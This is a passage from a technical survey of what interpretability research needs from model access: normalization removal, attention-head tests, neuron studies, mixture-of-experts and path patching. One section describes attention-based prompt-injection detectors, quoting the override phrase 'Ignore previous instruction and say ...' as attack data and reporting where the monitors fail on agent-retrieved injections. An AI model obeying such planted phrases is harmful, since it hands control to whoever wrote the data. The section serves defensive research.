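Another way to deal with the scale is to replace it in each LayerNorm with a fixed average. Heimersheim first did this for GPT-2 small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. Replacing every scale at once ruined the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and fine-tuned between changes, for 300 steps in total on the smallest model and 800 on the largest. In the finished model, normalized values are a linear function of the stream, so the user can undo the known constants and subtract to get correct updates.

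Accuracy usually fell only slightly. On held-out web text, the smallest model's loss was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for the fine-tuned control, and the largest model's was 2.51, compared with 2.48. But on another dataset, the Pile, the largest model's average loss was 130 because it was wildly overconfident on a small number of sequences. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

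These models are imperfect stand-ins for the originals. The version of GPT-2 Medium without normalization was more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86. The three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected its loss, as expected if they work through the normalization scale, although fine-tuning alone had also weakened them. The first token's vector no longer had an unusual length, and fewer heads attended strongly to that token.

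Removing normalization didn't improve every method researchers expected it to help. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing one activation with its value from another prompt. Baroni and colleagues applied it to the residual stream entering each layer of GPT-2 small, on 480 prompts about which of two people received something, and compared the estimates with the effects of actually replacing the activations. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, which suggests that most of their error comes from the model's other nonlinear steps.

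## Can attention heads be studied without their outputs and patterns?

A researcher who has the weights and the residual stream at every position can recompute everything a head computed. Without the weights, they see only the sum of what a layer's heads and MLP added, and many different sets of head outputs would give the same sum.

| What the researcher does | Hook point | What the residual stream alone shows |
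|---|---|---|
| Reads where a head attends | Attention pattern, or queries and keys | That information arrived, but not from which token |
| Measures what a head writes | Head output, or the averaged values r plus W_O | The total for the whole layer |
| Removes or steers a head | Write access to the head output or r | The effect of changing the input to every later component |

### Finding induction heads from their patterns

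Induction heads continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. If a text mentions "Marta Novak" and later "Marta", an induction head at the second "Marta" attends to "Novak" and raises its logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write this rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B] in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They define an induction head as one that both attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying).

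The prefix-matching test generates 25 random tokens and repeats the sequence four times. Because the tokens are random, only the repetition can guide a head's attention. If the sequence contains "lamp river nine", the test measures how much attention the head at the second "river" gives to the first "nine". The prefix-matching score averages these attention weights over the whole text and over ten such texts. Computing it requires only attention patterns.

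Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran a similar test on Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. About 3% scored 0.3 or higher, and the highest score was 0.98. However, scores from different code may not be comparable. With four repeats, a plain average over every relevant attention weight can't exceed 0.5, because each token's attention weights sum to one and tokens in later repeats must split their attention between two or three earlier copies. A score of 0.98 therefore requires a different calculation, such as summing each token's attention to the earlier copies before averaging.

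The copying test also requires head outputs. Olsson and colleagues multiply a head's output by the unembedding and measure the share of the total increase in logits that goes to the token the head attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. These heads attend to the same tokens an induction head would, but mostly raise the logits of other tokens. A researcher who had only the attention patterns would mistake them for induction heads.

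A residual-only user who has the unembedding could run the same repeated text and see which layer updates raise the correct next token's logit. The information must have come through attention from an earlier copy of the text. But the user couldn't tell which head moved it, or whether the layer's MLP was only amplifying information that an earlier layer had moved.

### Recomputing a pattern that the model never stored

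The memory needed to store a full attention pattern grows with the square of the text's length. FlashAttention and similar programs don't store patterns, so their memory use grows only in proportion to the length, as Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey of attention methods.

FlashAttention keeps a running total of the exponentiated scores for each query, along with its running average of the values. Suppose the first block of keys has two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. Their exponentials are about 7.4 and 2.7, so the first token's weight is provisionally 73%. The next block has one token with a score of 3, whose exponential is about 20.1. The total rises from 10.1 to 30.2, and the first token's weight falls to 24%. By then the program has discarded that token's score, so it corrects the running average without storing the final weights.

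A tool that saves queries q and keys k can compute the weights afterwards:

**A(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d_h) / Σ_(m ≤ i) exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d_h)**

Here d_h is the width of a head. In models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, the tool has to use the rotated versions.

The softmax denominator includes every token up to position i, so saving keys only for the tokens of interest isn't enough to compute their attention weights. But it is enough to compute the ratio of the attention that two parts of a text receive from position i, because the shared denominator cancels.

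Many methods use only the last token's row of the attention pattern. For one GPT-2 small head and a 1,024-token text, computing that row takes one query and 1,024 keys, or 65,600 numbers, while the full pattern has more than a million entries. IBM's vLLM plugin recomputes attention this way. Someone with only the residual stream and the model's weights can do the same after computing the queries and keys.

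### Detecting prompt injection from a few heads

The prompt-injection monitor in IBM's plugin uses such rows. Its method comes from *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which found that during an attack, certain heads at the last token attend less to the original instruction and more to the injected one.

To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired each with an instruction to say a particular word. They then made attack versions by adding "Ignore previous instruction and say ..." to the sentences. For every head, they measured how much attention the last token gave to the original instruction. They kept a head only if its average without the attack, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average with the attack, plus four standard deviations. In Llama-3-8B, this left roughly three heads, or about 0.3% of the total.

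The detector averages the attention that these heads give to the instruction and treats a low average as a sign of an attack. Hung and colleagues measured its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5. On a public dataset from the company deepset, the selected Llama heads reached 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads.

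*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested the method on harder cases. It used the same five models and confirmed the deepset result, with an average AUROC of 0.97. But on AgentDojo, where the attacks are hidden in data that an AI agent retrieves with its tools, the average fell to 0.57. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 51 AgentDojo samples.

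Part of the problem was how Attention Tracker chose heads. Its selection rule discards heads that give the instruction a larger share of their attention during attacks, and 41.7% of heads in Qwen2-1.5B did so during AgentDojo attacks. Kawasaki and Lee replaced the rule with a classifier that learns a positive or negative weight for every head. Trained on AgentDojo, the classifier reached 0.94, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker with the same training data.

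They also tested a linear classifier that needs only hidden states, trained on the last layer's vector at the last token. Trained and tested on the same dataset, it scored between 0.87 and 0.99, about as well as the classifier that used attention (0.89 to 0.94). On datasets it hadn't been trained on, it averaged 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the attention classifier and 0.75 for Attention Tracker. The advantage of using attention patterns was therefore clearest on unfamiliar attacks. But the last layer may be a poor place to look for signs of an attack, and a classifier on a middle layer might have narrowed the gap.

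Storing full attention patterns raised peak memory from 1.7 GB to 9.6 GB for a 2,048-token text, while the hidden-state classifier needed 2.2 GB. Most of the extra memory used to store patterns was avoidable, because both attention methods used only the last row of each pattern.

Outsiders can't run the Attention Tracker detector on a closed model because they can't see its attention patterns. Hung and colleagues suggest that the developer could release the average attention score instead, which would let users run the detector.

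### Shared keys, latent attention and linear attention

The recomputation formula assumes that each head has its own keys, but in many newer models several heads share them. Llama-3-8B has 32 heads per layer but only eight sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. The four heads have separate queries, so they still have separate patterns and outputs. Sharing cuts the space needed for saved keys to a quarter, but the tool has to match each head with the right set. Overwriting a key or value affects all four heads, so a researcher who wants to change only one has to overwrite its pattern or output instead.

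DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which stores one short vector c for each token. Each head could obtain its key by multiplying c by a matrix U of its own, but fast inference code applies the matrix to the query instead:

q · (U c) = (Uᵀ q) · c

The scores are the same on both sides, but the full keys are never computed, so a hook can read only c in their place. Recomputing the attention pattern then requires c, the transformed queries, and a small extra key that encodes position and is shared by all the heads.

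Linear attention layers, such as those with Kimi Delta Attention, have no softmax pattern to recompute. In the simplest form, a head's output for a query q is

output = Σ_j (k(j) · q) v(j)

The number k(j) · q acts as an attention weight, but it can be negative, and the numbers for one query don't have to sum to one. Kimi Delta Attention also weakens and overwrites old entries in its memory, so a token's influence depends on everything after it. Replaying the updates can still show how much each earlier value contributes. But a prefix-matching score of 0.3, or an alarm threshold for Attention Tracker, means little when the weights aren't shares of a total. Head outputs are easier to carry over, since each head still adds a vector to the residual stream.

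### Attending to a token and using it

Retrieval heads copy information from a long context into the model's answer, and researchers disagree about whether to identify them by their patterns or by their outputs. The original test, as *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes it, gives the model a question whose answer is hidden among irrelevant passages. While the model writes the answer, the test counts how often each head attends to the hidden token that the model is copying. Heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads. According to *DySCO* (2026), they make up less than 5% of the heads in a typical model.

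This test needed only attention patterns. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) argues that the test can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text. Its own method also relies on attention, but measures how much runs from the question to the context. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* instead scores a head by what it adds to the answer's logit.

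The two approaches can disagree because a head can attend to a token but use little of its information. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of conflicting instructions, measures the difference by splitting each head's direct logit attribution by source token. It first multiplies the answer's unembedding direction by the transpose of W_O. The dot product of the result with a token's value vector is what that token would add to the answer's logit if it received all of the head's attention.

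Suppose a head works with vectors two numbers wide, and the resulting direction is (2, −1). The head gives 90% of its attention to a token with value (1, 2) and 10% to a token with value (5, 0). Leaving normalization aside, the contributions are

0.9 × (2 − 2) = 0

0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1

The head's whole contribution comes from the token it barely attends to. A hook on r would return the average, (1.4, 1.8), which gives the same total of 1 but doesn't show which token the contribution came from.

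A user with only residual-stream access sees just the layer's total, which would sometimes be enough. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) searched several models for the components behind sign errors in mathematics. The researchers calculated every head's direct contribution to the sign the model wrote, then removed heads to test their importance. The strongest single head had less than 7% of the combined effect of the MLPs, and removing it didn't change the sign in any of the errors. In Qwen, they also removed all of layer 77's attention at once, a test that needs only a hook on the layer's combined attention output, and this corrected none of the 44 errors in the first set and none of the 147 in a second.

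In Gemma, attribution and removal gave different results. Some late heads contributed nothing directly to the sign, but removing them changed the model's preference because later MLPs responded to their outputs.

### Removing and steering heads

Researchers usually remove a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many texts. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) checks induction heads by removing each one this way and measuring how much the correct token's logit drops.

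Crosbie and Shutova tested whether induction heads matter for learning from examples in a prompt. In one task, Llama-3-8B had to decide whether four letters formed a repeating pair, as in "X H X H". The labels were "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt. The researchers removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a control, the same number of random heads from the same layers. They also tried blocking only attention to tokens that had followed similar ones earlier, leaving the heads otherwise intact. With ten examples in the prompt, the accuracies were:

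| Change to the model | 1% of heads (about 10) | 3% of heads (about 31) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Remove random heads | 85.9% | 79.7% |
| Block the induction pattern | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| Remove induction heads | 59.7% | 51.5% |

Chance is 50%. Blocking the pattern did about four fifths as much damage as removing the heads, so most of the effect seems to come from where these heads attend. Removing the heads requires write access to their outputs, and blocking the pattern requires write access to the attention scores before the softmax.

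Removing a head may change where later heads attend, so Olsson and colleagues also tested removing heads from their small models while keeping all attention patterns frozen, as Elhage and colleagues had done. This isolates the head's effect on the information that later heads carry, but it requires write access to every pattern.

If two heads do the same job, removing either has little effect, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Removing one head at a time can therefore miss both. One remedy is to remove many at once. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes removing a random 75% of a model's heads 10,000 times for each sample, then fitting a linear regression that predicts the answer's logit from which heads remained. The regression gives each head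 a score.

Removing some attention heads can improve a model. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, studied StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They trained an image model on 256 × 256 attention patterns and used its output to predict whether the next piece of Java code would be correct. The predictions were right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. Removing heads they had identified with the predictor raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but performance quickly collapsed when they removed too many.

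A user with only residual-stream access can imitate removing a head if they have the weights and can add a different vector at each position. They recompute the layer without the head, subtract the real x_(l+1) from the result, and add the difference to the stream after the layer. Later layers then receive the same input as they would without the head, apart from rounding. The user has to repeat this for each affected layer and each generated token, and anyone who can do this could usually run the model with component-level hooks.

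Steering is easier from outside the layer. Inference-time intervention, a method for making models more truthful, adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected heads. This is the same as adding them at the layer's midpoint, between attention and the MLP. If the user adds them at the end of the layer instead, that layer's MLP is the only component that no longer receives them.

Hung and colleagues mention "function vectors", through which a small set of heads represents a task such as giving antonyms. Researchers build one by averaging each of those heads' outputs over example prompts and summing the averages. They can then add the result to the residual stream to make the model perform the task without examples. Using a function vector requires only residual-stream access, but building one this way is harder because it also requires the heads' outputs.

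### Is a head the right unit?

All these methods assume that individual heads have functions worth describing, but the functions a model learns in training may not correspond to individual heads.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on transformers for which the correct computation is known. The researchers trained them on sequences produced by several independent hidden processes. Predicting such a sequence requires a separate running estimate for each process, and the models kept these estimates in perpendicular parts of the residual stream. The heads did not have to be divided by process in the same way, because the required updates constrain only their combined contribution. Some heads specialized in one process, some shared a process with other heads, and some worked on several at once. The arrangement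 depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

For example, suppose the correct update has to include 0.6 of what the previous token says about one process. In one model, head 1 gives that token an attention weight of 0.8 and passes on half of the information, while head 2 gives it 0.2 and passes on everything:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

In another model, the weights are 0.3 and 0.6, and head 1 is the one that passes on everything:

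0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6

The update is the same even though the attention patterns look quite different. The study introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that combines attention patterns with what the heads' value and output matrices pass on. This measure can recover the shared computation even when the individual patterns cannot be interpreted on their own.

This is a reason to be careful about interpreting heads one at a time, but the residual stream is still not a sufficient substitute. The stream at the midpoint shows the combined update but not which tokens it came from. Calculating effective subspace attention requires the patterns and matrices of every contributing head, so a tool that saves only a few heads would give an incomplete answer.

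Language models also show signs of sharing work across attention heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weight matrices into simpler parts and finds that none of the parts used for queries and keys is confined to one head. The paper treats this as weak evidence, since a part can have weight in a head without doing anything important there. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The form with the most compact representation in the residual stream had no attention head of its own. Adding its main directions to the stream reproduced nearly all the behaviour, so a residual-only interface would suit steering it well.

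Other studies find heads with clear functions. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads in a model that places digits in a grid, as in Sudoku. One head attends to digits already placed in a group of columns. It lowers a digit's logit for every cell in a column that already contains that digit, and raises it for every cell in a column that doesn't. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2 on phrases beginning with "with" that could describe either an instrument or an attribute. Only one head showed a strong direct preference between the two readings.

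Some of the best evidence for specialization comes from induction heads. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports replacing the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with simple rules. For a head that attends to the previous token, the rule recovered 99% of the performance that would be lost by removing the head. For an induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and a slightly more detailed rule recovered another 10%. Induction heads also recur across tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) looked for the components that Pythia models use to copy common and rare tokens. Every induction head in Pythia-1b, and seven of the eight in Pythia-410m, belonged to the core set of components shared across all the inputs.

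The number of heads may matter as well as their total size. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that differed only in how they divided the same total attention size into heads. Models with fewer, wider heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others and retrieved information better from long texts. If retrieval were spread evenly over all the heads, models with fewer heads should also have had fewer retrieval heads.

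When heads specialize, a monitor may need only a few of them. But choosing those few requires access to all the heads, and the ones chosen for one task may not work for another. For Qwen2-1.5B, the head weights that Kawasaki and Lee's classifier learned on AgentDojo had almost nothing in common with those it learned on the other datasets, although the small sample makes the comparison uncertain. A provider that exposes only a fixed list of heads has to guess which tasks its users will study.

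## Can MLP neurons be studied from outside the MLP?

A researcher can compute every neuron's activation at a token position from the MLP's weights and the residual stream at the layer's midpoint. The MLP's output isn't enough, even if the researcher knows which vector each neuron writes, because many sets of activations can produce the same output.

### From activations to output and back

Write n for the normalized midpoint at one position, and w_j and o_j for neuron j's input and output vectors. In GPT-2 small,

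s_j = GeLU(w_j · n + b_j)

m_l = Σ_j s_j o_j + bias

Most newer models, including Llama and Gemma, have gated MLPs. A gated neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is a product:

s_j = σ(g_j · n) × (u_j · n)

Here σ is a nonlinear function similar to GeLU. The output is still a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation. GeLU never returns less than about −0.17, but the second factor here can be strongly negative, so a gated neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it.

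Working backwards from the MLP's output to its neuron activations is harder. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and three neurons write in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the MLP output is (2, 2), the activations could be (2, 2, 0), (1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 2), so the output alone doesn't determine how much the third neuron contributed.

GPT-2 small's output matrix turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so the activations can change in at least 2,304 independent directions without affecting the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer and a 4,096-dimensional stream, there are at least 10,240 such directions. GeLU's lower limit rules out some alternative activations, but small changes in any of these directions will almost always keep every activation within its range. Choosing the solution with the fewest active neurons is a guess. In the example,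 it would pick (0, 0, 2) whatever the true activations were.

Even a correct activation doesn't show how much a neuron contributes unless the weights are also known. In a gated MLP, doubling a neuron's up-projection weights u_j and halving its output weights o_j doubles its activation s_j on every text but leaves the model's output unchanged. To compare neurons fairly, a researcher needs s_j o_j, the vector each neuron adds to the residual stream.

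### What the midpoint restores

With the midpoint and the weights, the user can apply the activation formula directly. For one neuron in GPT-2 small, this takes 768 multiplications after the normalization. A user who has only x_l must first recompute the layer's attention.

The user can also check the result by adding Σ_j s_j o_j and the bias to the midpoint. The sum should equal x_(l+1), apart from rounding, so a forgotten bias or a wrong normalization scale will cause a mismatch.

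For open-weight models, a hook at the midpoint can replace a hook on the neurons. Without the MLP's weights, the same hook shows only the neurons' combined output.

### The steps of a neuron study

| Step | What it requires | What layer boundaries alone give |
|---|---|---|
| Find the texts that activate a neuron most | Its activations over a large collection of texts | Nothing about single neurons |
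| Describe the neuron | Those texts and activations | Nothing about single neurons |
| Measure its direct effect on logits | Activation, output vector, final normalization and unembedding | The layer's total |
| Remove or rescale it | Write access to the activation, or to the stream if the user knows s_j o_j | The effect of changing the whole stream |

The first step usually requires running millions of tokens through the model. At 2 bytes per number, GPT-2 small's neuron activations for 10 million tokens would take up 737 GB. But a researcher typically needs only a few strongly activating excerpts per neuron, so a program running beside the model can discard everything else as it goes. Five excerpts of 64 tokens for each of the 36,864 neurons take up about 24 MB of activations.

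OpenAI automated the second step in 2023. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 reads five such excerpts and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Given only this explanation and some new text, GPT-4 then predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), a newer system for neurons that respond to several things, still scores its explanations this way.

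Explanations need to be checked against unseen text because a vague one can fit all the top excerpts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that when human raters see only strongly activating inputs, the evaluation measures only recall, the share of those inputs that match the explanation. On that measure, "English text" would get a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to the names of rivers. Scores also depend on the procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which applies this kind of scoring to learned features instead of neurons, attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the pipeline.

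An explanation based on inputs doesn't cover the neuron's effect on the output. *ADAG* (2026) therefore also has a language model describe which continuations a neuron promotes or suppresses. Part of the direct effect can be computed from the weights alone, because the dot product of o_j with a token's unembedding vector is the same on every text. Multiplying this product by s_j and dividing by the final scale gives the neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit on one text. These scores miss neurons that work mainly by changing that scale, such as the confidence-regulating neurons described in the earlier section on normalization. Gradients also capture indirect effects, but they require a backward pass, which few residual-only interfaces offer.

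Removing a neuron is simpler than removing an attention head, because the MLP is the last component in a layer to write to the residual stream. In GPT-2, subtracting s_j o_j from x_(l+1) affects later layers exactly as setting the activation s_j to zero would. The user needs an interface that can add a different vector at each position, since s_j changes from token to token. To remove neurons in several layers, they also have to recompute the later activations after each earlier edit. In models that normalize the MLP output before adding it, such as Gemma 3, the user has to recompute the normalized output without the neuron.

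### Do a few neurons predict hallucinations?

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that are active when a model states something false. They asked six models trivia questions, sampled ten answers to each and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of the vector it added relative to the whole MLP output:

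contribution = ‖s_j o_j‖ / ‖m_l‖

They averaged this over the words of the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. Then they trained a linear classifier with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero, and called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. These made up less than 0.1% of each model's neurons, including roughly nine of the 458,752 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Classifiers built on the H-Neurons were right on 70% to 84% of new trivia answers, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. They also did better on biomedical questions and, in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, on questions about things that don't exist. On those questions, Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neuron classifier was right 43% of the time, compared with 51% for random neurons.

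Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, although compliance in some models rose and fell as the factor increased.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection worked again, and on trivia, nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons gave an AUROC of 0.81.

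Changing the neurons had a much weaker effect. Setting Gemma's nine neurons to zero lowered its accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons in the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop also appeared in the control. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell by 0.9 percentage points, while the random control raised it by 1.8 points. The researchers report both drops as statistically significant, but their test compared the altered model with the unmodified one, not with the control.

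The selected neurons weren't unique either. Across three datasets, 19 of Gemma's 22 selected neurons had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier hadn't selected. When Cavus and colleagues switched to a penalty that shares weight among correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selections remained near the top. No neuron was selected for all three datasets, but a classifier trained on trivia still reached an AUROC of 0.87 on biomedical questions.

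The warning signs of a hallucination seem to involve many neurons, and the method picks a few representatives. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that detected hallucinations from hidden states. If the aim is only to detect them, a probe on the residual stream may be enough. Testing whether particular neurons cause the behaviour requires access to their activations and a control at least as strict as the one Cavus and colleagues used.

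### Finding neurons without recording them

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (*NEAT*, 2025) used only final-layer vectors and the model's weights to search for neurons linked to a concept. They averaged GPT-2 large's last-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and fed the average back into the model as if it were a token's embedding. They then set each neuron's output vector to zero in turn, passed the layer's result straight to the final normalization and unembedding, and measured how much the log-probabilities of hate-related words changed.

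This method suits someone who has the model's weights and saved residual streams. However, its activations come from an artificial input, an average of final-layer vectors, which may not resemble what the first layer receives from real text. The top-ranked neurons are therefore candidates that still need testing on real text.

The tests on hate speech are hard to interpret. After the researchers turned off the top ten neurons, the model assigned an average probability of about 0.000005 to the correct last token of ten hateful sentences. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give 0.00002. Doing worse than a uniform guess probably indicates general damage to the model. The results can't rule this out, because all the test sentences were hateful and the seven rival methods for choosing neurons didn't include random selection.

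The results on gender were more selective. Kavuri and colleagues had the model predict whether short biographies described men or women. Turning off a single "female" neuron cut accuracy on women's biographies from 95% to 14%, while accuracy on men's stayed near 98%. But the test compares the total probability of masculine words with that of feminine words. Turning off a neuron that only raises the logits of words like "she" would produce the same result, even if the rest of the model still represented the person's gender.

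### Neurons or learned features?

A common objection to studying single neurons is that many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept, so each neuron takes part in several concepts.

Researchers have responded by training separate networks to find features that are easier to interpret. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the two main kinds. A sparse autoencoder takes the residual stream x, computes a long list of feature activations f of which only a few are active, and rebuilds the stream from them:

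f = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

A transcoder takes the MLP's input and predicts its output, so it stands in for the MLP. Training one requires the midpoint and m_l, while an autoencoder on the layer boundaries needs only the residual stream and therefore suits residual-only interfaces.

But an autoencoder trained on the residual stream describes what the stream contains, not which neurons put it there. Suppose a feature for French text is active in x_9. An attention head in layer 2 may have written it, or 50 neurons in layer 7. If e is the row of W_enc that detects the feature, the neurons' contributions in layer l are the last term in

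e · x_(l+1) = e · x_l + e · a_l + Σ_j s_j (e · o_j) + constant

The user can compute e · o_j from the model's weights, but still needs the s_j to find out which neurons activated the feature on a given text.

Learned features have their own problems. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoders (roughly 11 shared features out of 20) and 0.79 for its transcoders. Some of the change may reflect real differences in how the model processed the sentence, since such replacements also changed its top prediction 21% of the time.

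In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researchers ranked neurons or features by their effect on this preference, kept the top ones and replaced all the others with their average activations. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

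faithfulness = (kept units only − nothing kept) / (full model − nothing kept)

Each term is the average logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb. A score of 1 means the kept units reproduce the full model's preference. The researchers also checked that removing the kept units destroyed the preference. About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures, roughly as well as the autoencoder features. Using neurons required no trained substitute, so there was no reconstruction error.

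With a standard attribution method, circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because each neuron has its own nonlinearity, whereas the output's coordinates are arbitrary axes. A hook on the MLP output m_l therefore captures everything the MLP wrote, but is a poor starting point for finding the few units responsible.

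They also examined how the chat version of the model works out that the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

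The Texas evidence is less systematic than the grammar test because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and adjusted the strength separately for each group. They also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B instead of hand-picking tasks. They recorded the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers, grouped neurons that appeared together unusually often, and then tested the groups on new prompts.

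After "an", one group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel. Removing these neurons greatly changed the model's predictions, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (zero would mean no change). Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. The researchers then kept only the original six and four others that matter on many kinds of prompt, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. The median divergence was 0.053.

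Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because the others compensated, as redundant attention heads also can. Finding such a group requires activations and gradients throughout the model, and testing it requires write access to several layers in the same run.

The method explains only a small part of the model's behaviour so far. Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues studied only the last position of each prompt, so they would have missed groups that work across several positions. The results support neurons as useful units for describing frequent, well-defined jobs such as grammar and formatting, but leave open whether neurons can also describe the rest of the model's computation.

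### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the highest-scoring experts run. If p_e is the weight that the router gives to expert e, the layer's output is

m_l = Σ_(chosen e) p_e Σ_j s_(e,j) o_(e,j)

A neuron's activation alone no longer determines what the neuron adds, because the same activation contributes twice as much when p_e doubles. An interface for neuron analysis therefore also has to expose the indices of the chosen experts and their weights. The router's scores for the other experts are useful too, since they show how close the decision was. With eight experts per token and 2 bytes per number, the indices and weights take up only 32 bytes per token per layer.

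The router also affects the search for strongly activating texts. A neuron in an expert that didn't run has no activation, which isn't the same as an activation of zero. A neuron's top texts therefore reflect both what the router sends to its expert and what the neuron responds to. To separate the two, a researcher can run the expert on tokens that the router sent elsewhere, though the neuron's responses to those tokens play no part in the model's normal operation.

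A user with the midpoint and all the weights can usually recompute the router's choices, though some layers, such as DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture-of-experts layers, also need the token's ID. Rounding errors matter more here than in an ordinary MLP, where a tiny error in the midpoint causes only a tiny error in each activation. If two experts score 0.301 and 0.300 for the last slot, the same error can reverse their order, and the user then computes activations for thousands of neurons that never ran. Recording the router's choices during the original run avoids this.

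Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post about collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model, lists mixture-of-experts layers among the things that make such models harder to work with. These layers don't rule out neuron analysis, though, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that small sets of neurons carry out computations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

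## What does path patching need, and what is left of it between whole layers?

Path patching tests whether one component affects another along a particular route through the model. The standard version needs read and write access to individual attention heads. A researcher with access only at layer boundaries can still run the test between whole layers, even without the model's weights, but can't tell which heads are responsible for an effect.

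The method compares two prompts. The original prompt is one on which the model does something worth explaining, and the new prompt is nearly the same except that the relevant information differs. Ordinary activation patching swaps in one component's output from the new prompt and lets everything later respond, so the effect may pass through any number of later components. Path patching makes the replacement on one connection only. Barez and colleagues define the effect of the connection from component i to component j as

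effect(i → j) = M(original run) − M(run in which only j receives i's new output)

where M is a measure of the model's behaviour, such as the difference between two logits.

### The four passes

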